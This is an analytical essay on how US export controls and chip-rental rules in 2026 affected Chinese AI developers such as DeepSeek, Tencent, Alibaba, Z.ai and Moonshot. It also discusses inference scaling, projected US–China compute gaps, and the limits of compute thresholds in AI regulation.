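**DeepSeek** is the clearest case of rationing. Some users received a notice citing insufficient computing power, and some reached their daily limit in less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum message length to about 40,000 characters and stopped people from continuing conversations that had been inactive for seven days, or in some cases only 72 hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. Long messages and old conversations take a lot of computing resources. To let someone resume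 a long conversation, DeepSeek must either keep its KV cache in the meantime or process the whole text again.

The new US rule on rented chips probably did not cause DeepSeek's chat limits. Users first reported the limits on 15 November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026), and the Commerce Department announced the rule the next day.

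Rapid growth in demand is a better explanation. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose from 15.8 trillion tokens a week in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in the second week of November, according to Yicai. Other companies may have hosted some of that traffic, but DeepSeek's own service also had at least five partial outages or other faults after the start of October, including one that lasted five hours.

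*DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (21st Century Business Herald, 2026) describes DeepSeek's usage limits as the first real ones on free users since the company's founding. Restrictions in May had mainly targeted people who used automated programs to exploit the free service. The new limits didn't apply to DeepSeek's paid API, which has separate rules. DeepSeek could have raised money from its heaviest users, but it offered no paid subscription for its app. A free service can run short of chips even when the company has plenty, so the limits partly reflect DeepSeek's choice not to charge.

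DeepSeek had also reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in October, mainly to build computing infrastructure. It may not have had time to buy chips with the money and get them running. Anthropic tightened its usage limits in March 2026 even though it can buy American chips freely, so rationing alone doesn't prove that export controls are the cause.

**Tencent** spoke more directly about the rule. On 18 November its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next Hunyuan model would take longer to train. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said Tencent saw no effect on its cloud business because that business mainly runs inference. He said Tencent could now run inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026).

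Tencent's recent results support the claim that it has enough chips for inference. Its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter, up from 21% in the second, and it began renting out some of its GPUs, which it had previously declined to do. Because of the recent changes, it was also leaving some computing contracts it had paid for in advance, as 卫夕指北 reports.

Tencent hasn't disclosed how much of its inference runs on its own chips. Its work assistant, WorkBuddy, uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day, roughly as many as Google processed daily across all its services in early 2026. WorkBuddy also uses models from other Chinese developers, and Tencent may pay those companies to run some of them. For WeChat's new assistant, Tencent uses a smaller and weaker model so that it can eventually offer the assistant to all 1.4 billion users. Chinese chips may therefore be enough to run Tencent's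 current services but not to give every user its best model.

**Alibaba**'s AI and cloud revenue rose 53% in the third quarter, but chief executive Eddie Wu said chip limits might slow growth to 30–45% before it recovers to 50% or more in 2028. Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026).

Reports differ on whether Alibaba lowered its growth target. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that the target for the year starting in April "remains" 30–45%. ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) describes that range as a possible cut after the US rule. Both reports concern future growth, so neither shows that Alibaba has turned customers away. But the range is well below Alibaba's latest growth rate, and Wu said the rule would affect next year's products and services.

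**Z.ai** had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. Two people told Reuters that it missed this date, and one of them said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the US chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

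Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai has improved its model without first training a larger one, though it still wants to build one.

**Moonshot** has the most to lose from the rule because it trains its models mainly on rented chips and prefers suppliers abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all access to computing abroad, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has looked for more capacity in Europe, but the US rule applies there too, so it would have to use licensed suppliers or rent too little computing to require a licence.

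The company has also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, as The Information reported and 陳 recounts. The Business Times gives a late-2026 rental price of $7.19 an hour for an Nvidia B300, so $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year. That is more computing than one data centre could offer a Chinese company without a licence.

Like Z.ai, Moonshot has problems besides chips. A person familiar with the company said that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, and Moonshot has reportedly started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Access to chips and access to models for distillation became harder at around the same time, so outsiders can't attribute the whole delay to compute. All these claims about Moonshot and Z.ai come from unnamed people, and neither company responded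 to Reuters.

The rule's grace period meant that existing providers didn't yet have to cut off their Chinese customers, but companies reacted at once. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. According to reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, data centre operators with Chinese customers were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Chinese developers could therefore lose access to future capacity before the licensing deadline, even if their existing rentals continue.

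### Customers and research compete for the same chips

Chinese executives disagreed about whether training or inference would run short of chips first. In May 2025, Lau told analysts that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. He expected inference to need many more chips, partly because reasoning models write long chains of thought, and planned to meet that need with more efficient software, smaller models and chips available in China. By November 2026, he thought Tencent's chip supply for inference was secure but expected its training to slow down.

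In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research. He said his own team was stretched thin and spent most of its resources serving customers. He spoke before the rule on rented chips, so that rule can't have caused this competition for chips between research and serving customers.

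DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar complaint to investors in July 2026. Yicai reports that he called compute the biggest problem in AI and said his team knew what to train and how, but lacked the resources. He also told them that DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, rather than quick growth in users or revenue. The November limits fit those priorities, since they save chips for other uses by giving free users less.

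Liang was raising money when he made these remarks, and Lau and Wu were speaking to investors, so all three had reasons to present their companies well or explain why they needed more money. Still, Liang and Lin both described compute as a limit on research after DeepSeek and Alibaba had learned how to build reasoning models. Their accounts are stronger evidence that compute still matters than the limits on DeepSeek's free service, because any company can run short of capacity for a free service.

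### Can Chinese chips take over?

For inference, Huawei's chips can come close to the performance of the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used in early 2025. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Zuo, Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second while keeping the delay between a user's tokens below 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek's Nvidia H800s each generated about 1,850 a second, at a similar speed for each user.

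The Huawei system served fewer people at higher speeds. When the researchers limited the delay to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip. Huawei engineers took part in the test, so the results probably show the system close to its best. Even at the higher output, giving 100 million people ten long answers a day would take tens of thousands of chips, and Huawei has to supply many customers besides one AI developer.

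Tencent has made similar claims for Chinese chips in general. Lau said efficient models such as Hy4 Flash could run entirely on them, according to 周琦's *买算力烧穿现金流，腾讯这次真急了* (2026). Such models are easier to run than the largest ones, and Tencent charges 95% less for Hy4 Flash than for the full Hy4.

There is less public evidence about RL. A developer could generate rollouts on Huawei chips and keep its scarce Nvidia chips for updating the model. If generation takes two thirds of RL's chip time, as in the earlier illustration, moving it to Huawei chips would let the same Nvidia chips support about three times as much RL.

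However, combining two makers' chips could add to the small mismatches in token probabilities that held back RL in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. A developer would need to match the chips' calculations closely or correct for the differences.

Training the model on Chinese chips has been harder. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei chips for inference. More than a year later, 卫夕指北 still expressed hope that DeepSeek's efforts with Ascend would soon succeed.

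Alibaba says it has got further with chips from its own chip company, T-Head, and is using them to train the next Qwen model. Ganglani reports that Wu told analysts current T-Head chips could already support training of very large models, but Yicai Global reports that he expects full support by the first quarter of 2027. A finished Qwen model trained on T-Head chips would be better evidence than either statement, especially since Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong and would benefit from confidence in its chips.

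Even if the chips work well, Alibaba doesn't yet have enough for everything. It plans to give its own models and closest partners priority for T-Head's best chips, and to buy more chips from other makers for inference. After 2027, it expects T-Head to supply most of its new AI chips. Z.ai has started using part of a data centre with Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to talk to Chinese chipmakers about training. But a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the computing power available in China couldn't replace what the company might lose abroad.

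### How large the compute gap could become

Much of what happens next will depend on how many working chips Chinese factories can produce. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated, under each of two US policies, how the compute installed in the United States might compare with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

| US policy | Ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows well | In 2030, if it grows poorly |
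|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies can rent chips through large American cloud providers | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Under the strict policy, the ratio doubles from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. By 2030, the ratio depends much more on how much Chinese factories produce. If Chinese production grows well, China would be no worse off relative to the United States under the strict policy than it would be under the looser policy with poor growth.

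The catch-up calculation gives a rough estimate of how much these ratios might delay followers' models. If the training compute followers need to reach a fixed level of ability falls 16-fold each year, doubling the compute gap adds about three months to their lag. If it falls threefold each year, doubling the gap adds nearly eight months. A gap of 17 to 1 rather than 5 to 1 would add about five months at the faster rate and 13 at the slower one. Stronger safeguards against distillation could make the slower rate more likely.

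These conversions assume that Chinese developers' training runs shrink in proportion to the country's total compute. Companies could keep more compute for training by serving fewer people, as DeepSeek may be doing, or by using smaller models, as Tencent does for WeChat. The ratio also compares countries, and the American total includes chips that serve users around the world. A Chinese developer with an unusually large share of domestic chips could stay much closer to the frontier than the national figures suggest.

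Rhodium Group expects US policy to fall between the two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree about how tight the controls should be. China would keep trying to replace American chips under either scenario.

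## Does the shift weaken or strengthen the case for limiting access to chips?

The shift does both, because governments limit chips for more than one purpose. Chip limits now do less to stop a rival from building a capable reasoning model, since the final training run can be small and methods spread within months, but they do more to restrict how many people the rival can serve and how much research it can do. The shift has also weakened laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models.

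### Two readings of DeepSeek's success

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued against the controls within days of R1's release. American companies with plenty of chips felt little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers had to find methods that needed fewer. The controls might therefore be speeding up China's progress. Once China could also make advanced chips, it would already have the better methods.

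This argument rests on two weak assumptions, that scarcity caused the efficiency gains and that the gains would stay in China. DeepSeek designed its models around limited hardware, but Anthropic can buy any American chip and still trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Any developer without enough chips to test all its ideas has a reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on much larger fleets of chips.

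RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that if a shortage of compute led to better research, start-ups would be ahead of the companies that had invested over $500 million in chips. A shortage may push engineers to save compute, but it also leaves them fewer chips for testing ideas. RAND also thought R1 was a poor test of the controls, partly because DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100 chips before the restrictions began.

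*DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the opposite view. It treats the controls as a limit on China's total compute, so one laboratory's success is little evidence of whether they work. It also compares DeepSeek's savings to a trick that lets Henry Ford's cars go ten times farther on the same petrol, which would make oil reserves more valuable. That holds only if people respond by driving more than ten times as far. AI developers have responded this way so far, as Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year while the cost of a given ability falls about 13-fold.

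The foundation expected the controls to hurt more as China's stockpiled chips aged and Nvidia's newer ones improved. The delays and rationing at Chinese companies in November 2026 fit that forecast, though chips weren't the only cause.

The objection that has held up best is that the controls push Chinese companies toward local suppliers and so build the rival that Washington fears, as Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. Alibaba's growing use of its own chips fits this argument. But Mueller notes that Beijing discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips and launched a $47 billion chip fund in 2024, so it might well seek self-sufficiency even without the controls.

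In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the United States has the same lead in 2030 under strict controls with strong growth in Chinese chip production as under looser controls without that growth. So even if strict controls were the only cause of the growth, they would not reduce the US lead in 2030, and China would have less compute in the meantime. Mueller has a stronger argument when he warns that the controls can work only by covering more and more of the digital economy. They have already spread from chips to memory and then to rented computing.

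Somala agreed that inference made the stock of chips more important, but he thought the shift favoured China under the rules of early 2025. China could still buy the H20, and a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the newest chip's inference performance. Many Chinese companies also had scattered, idle chips that were of little use for pretraining but good enough for inference. He calculated that with a fifteenth of the hardware and 30 times the efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the United States.

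The last calculation is too generous. Its efficiency figure comes from the roughly 27-fold difference in cost between R1 and o1, and American developers could copy much of what DeepSeek had done. His other points are good reasons to count memory bandwidth and older chips when measuring China's capacity.

### Where the extra inference goes

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference to answer users or to train better models internally.

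If most of the added computing goes to serving users, a developer could run fewer copies of a new model. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies once training ends. If the model needs 100 times more inference per task to reach its level of ability, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

The first AI system to match a human worker would also cost more to run. If it would otherwise cost $1 an hour, using 100 times as much inference compute could raise that to $100 an hour, more than most people earn. Companies would have less reason to deploy it everywhere at once, which would give researchers and governments time to study it.

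Stolen or freely downloadable models would matter less too, because whoever obtains the parameters still has to pay for the computing needed to generate long answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, later added an exception for people who need only a few good answers, such as someone seeking help with a biological weapon, because inference scaling puts more models within their reach. It also lets rich users buy better answers than poor users can, and it may help smaller companies compete, because less of the cost is upfront and more of it comes from serving each customer.

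Developers would also depend less on giant data centres, since many smaller sites can generate answers. Governments would find it harder to track leading models by watching the largest sites, or to gain influence over developers by quickly approving their power plants. Ord expected export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI, because many more companies can supply inference.

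This mostly concerns smaller users, so it conflicts with RAND less than it seems to. A small group can find a few hundred chips among many suppliers, but a country that wants to serve hundreds of millions of people cannot get enough chips that way as long as the rules cover all the suppliers.

The consequences differ if developers use the extra inference for training. A developer can have a model reason at length to write and check good text, then pretrain the next model on it. Ord thought this might let pretraining grow again after developers had run short of high-quality human text.

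A more powerful version is iterated distillation and amplification, which DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind started with a model that chose moves without looking ahead. It amplified the model by letting it search through possible continuations, which improved its play but took far more computing. It then distilled the result by training the model to pick the stronger moves without searching, and repeated the process after every 25,000 games.

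After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

If language models improved in this way, several of the earlier consequences would reverse. The finished model would give good answers quickly, so its owner could run many copies and a thief would gain more from stealing it. Ord worried most about secrecy. A developer could keep improving a model without releasing it, and since the EU's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, outsiders might not know how close very powerful AI was.

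In October 2025, Ord thought it was a bad sign for the method that no laboratory had visibly made it work for language models. MIRI couldn't observe such a loop in 2026 either, but found that the conditions for one were in place. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks was falling by a median of about 73-fold a year, so it was becoming very cheap to produce reasoning for a new model to learn from.

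Developers have used the extra inference for both purposes. According to the SemiAnalysis estimates given earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic now use more compute for post-training than for serving users, so their internal use of compute deserves at least as much attention as the services they offer the public.

### Three aims of a chip limit

A government might limit access to chips to keep a rival from having any model of a given ability, to restrict how widely the rival can use such a model, or to slow the rival's research.

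The shift has made it much less likely that limiting chips can keep a rival from having a model at all. If the compute needed to match a fixed ability falls 16-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the necessary compute has to wait about ten months, compared with about two years if it falls threefold. The rival can also run a weaker model for longer on a few thousand important questions, or download an open model. The Foundation for American Innovation conceded in January 2025 that models of the 2024 generation would spread by default. A chip limit can still delay the newest abilities, especially those that a smaller model can't reach however long it runs.

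Chip limits can now more easily restrict how widely a rival uses a model. By the earlier estimate, long reasoning answers need at least ten times as many chips as short ones, so the same shortage affects a reasoning service much sooner. The effect fades for a given model as the computing needed to match its abilities falls, so chip limits mainly restrict use of the best recent models. They also work slowly, because chips bought before a ban stay useful for inference long after they are too slow for leading training runs.

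The shift also strengthens the case for limiting chips to slow research. RAND compares AI development to chemistry, in which a laboratory tries many mixtures and throws most of them away. RL has added rollouts and synthetic data to those experiments, and leaders at DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that compute limits their research. But developers who are behind need fewer experiments when they can copy a published method or train on a leading model's answers, so a chip limit slows original research more than it slows catching up.

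### When AI does the research

AI developers used to rely on people to design experiments and used chips only to run them. Agents can now do some of the design and programming, so chips also power some of the work that people did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models succeed half the time on some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

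Somala expects this to turn small leads in inference into large ones. More agents can explore more ideas at once, and their discoveries make the next agents better. But the agents also need chips to test their ideas, so a developer can't use all its chips to run agents.

More agents don't speed up research in proportion either. In Rhodium Group's looser scenario, the United States has seven times as much compute as China, so it could run roughly seven times as many agents. By Ord's estimate of how teams perform, putting seven times as many agents on one problem helps only as much as giving a single agent 2.6 to 3.9 times the tokens. Agents working on separate problems avoid that loss, but they compete for chips to run their experiments.

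Anthropic and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagree about how much such a lead is worth. Rhodium Group describes this as a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic argues that the United States has only a short time to use its compute lead before AI can build its successors without people. Huang expects AI to develop in a more ordinary way, so he thinks tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and waste the influence that comes from selling it chips.

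A lead becomes decisive only if it keeps growing. Suppose the leader's research makes its methods twice as efficient every four months, while a follower with fewer chips needs eight. The leader's advantage grows 2.8-fold in one year and 8-fold in two. But if the follower can copy everything the leader knew six months earlier, the leader's methods are never more than 2.8 times as efficient as the follower's, and secrecy would matter as much as chips.

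Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, which looks more like delayed copying than a growing gap. But people still did most of the research during that period. Rhodium Group writes that fully automatic self-improvement isn't yet possible but may be near, so past lags are limited evidence of how the gap would change once it arrived.

Anthropic also wants the United States to have a lead because it favours slowing American development for safety, and believes this is feasible only if China slows down too. If every leading American developer postponed its next model by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, the delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. This argument for chip limits requires a lead long enough for American developers to slow down, even if it isn't decisive.

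Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told a Senate committee that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. So he too wants America to lead in compute, and the two sides disagree mainly about how large the lead should be and whether selling chips to China protects it. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

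If self-improvement turns out to be gradual, chip limits still slow a rival's research, but the lost sales and influence become a stronger argument against the limits. China's policy weakens Huang's case, because the Chinese government steers its companies away from Nvidia and is unlikely to let them stay dependent on it for long.

### Laws that count training FLOP

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models or developers need special rules.

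| Rule | Training compute | What applies above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption that the model poses a systemic risk, with extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties, with revenue also taken into account |
| Anthropic's proposal for large US developers | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulation of the model |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10²² FLOP | Declaration, approval and oversight |
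| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Ban |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

These thresholds let a regulator ignore nearly all models and concentrate on a few expensive ones, but they work only if a model's ability depends closely on its training compute. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi uses R1 as a counterexample. R1 matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

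Longer thinking can also lift a model over the level that a threshold is supposed to mark. Ord uses this rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more inference compute gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude in training compute, so it performs like a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP.

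MIRI tested this tradeoff on published results and concluded that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as many tokens at inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). But the token counts in its main example, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. For a 1,000-fold cut in training compute, those two rates imply between about 3,000 and 16,000 times as much inference, so Ord's figure of 10,000 is reasonable as long as the tradeoff holds.

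MIRI doubts that more inference can make up for less training so far, because scores levelled off in every period it studied and models with more training did better at every token budget. Cost would be a smaller obstacle. Using 10,000 times as many tokens as a 10,000-token answer would take 100 million tokens, which DeepSeek's chips could generate for about $30 if they ran many short attempts in parallel. MIRI concludes that training thresholds are still useful but should allow for what a model can gain from inference.

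Better training methods can also produce strong models that fall below a regulatory compute threshold. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argued in December 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some strong models. He said that relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵.

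The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models but would still miss R1. It would also go out of date. By the calculation used above for a rival with a tenth of the compute, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in ten months to two years. The threshold would therefore have to keep falling to cover the same abilities, and each time it fell it would cover more models. Applying it only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, spares small ones the paperwork but misses a small company with an efficient method.

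### Agreements that depend on watching clusters

This problem is harder for international agreements, because inspectors have to find training runs that a developer wants to hide. backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal that calls for publishing advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster able to use them. If strong models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, computing outside the monitored clusters becomes dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in the plan, so a pause couldn't last as long.

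Vladimir Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require. By his estimate, matching Claude Fable 5 still takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, that would require running 39,000 H800s for three months, drawing about 55 megawatts. Inspectors looking for a site of that size would be very unlikely to miss it.

But they would need a suitable definition of a large cluster. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate trigger for data centres with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, so this run would have stayed below the trigger.

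Smaller runs are much harder to find. A developer willing to wait a year could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on about 970 H800s, using 1.4 megawatts. A single server with eight chips could reach MIRI's lowest threshold, 10²² FLOP, in about six weeks. An agreement with thresholds that low has to track the chips themselves, which makes controlling their sale and location more important.

### Possible repairs

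The simplest fix is to count RL as part of training compute. In early 2025, Caputo doubted that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would cover the new sources of ability unless it was read very broadly. Ord later took the view that inference during training does count. Neither reading covers the longer thinking that users pay for after training.

MIRI's treaty sets a separate compute threshold for post-training, so that nobody can turn an existing base model into a much stronger one unnoticed. The threshold has to be low to cover anything like R1. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, its RL took roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's limit. Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for those trained to use long reasoning. That would have covered R1, but he admits that it gives up much of the clarity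 that made thresholds attractive.

Regulators can also test finished models. The EU can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, regardless of its training compute. Ord notes that California couldn't do this under SB 53. Caputo warns that the EU's AI Office can't test every model, so the FLOP threshold may still determine in practice which ones get attention.

Test results depend heavily on how much reasoning the model is allowed. Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget they offer, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and log the reasoning in high-risk uses for auditors. The EU's code of practice already tells developers to take inference compute into account.

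These rules suit a company that runs its own model. Anyone who downloads an open model can exceed the tested budget, add tools or run thousands of attempts, so a test can show danger more reliably than safety. Logged reasoning may also differ from what determined the model's answer.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL, so o3 and GPT-4o look almost equal by it.

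None of these fixes works well for a model that a company uses only for its own research. Ord sees this as a reason to regulate companies as well as models, and to require companies to disclose their current abilities and near-term plans. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute.

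Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit all the compute a company uses to make its models more capable, so splitting one big run into many small ones would not get around the limit. The simplest rule would count all of the company's compute, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety work and for giving outsiders access. Inspectors would then have to tell these uses apart from capabilities work, though the same model may run on the same chips to help a customer or to design its successor.
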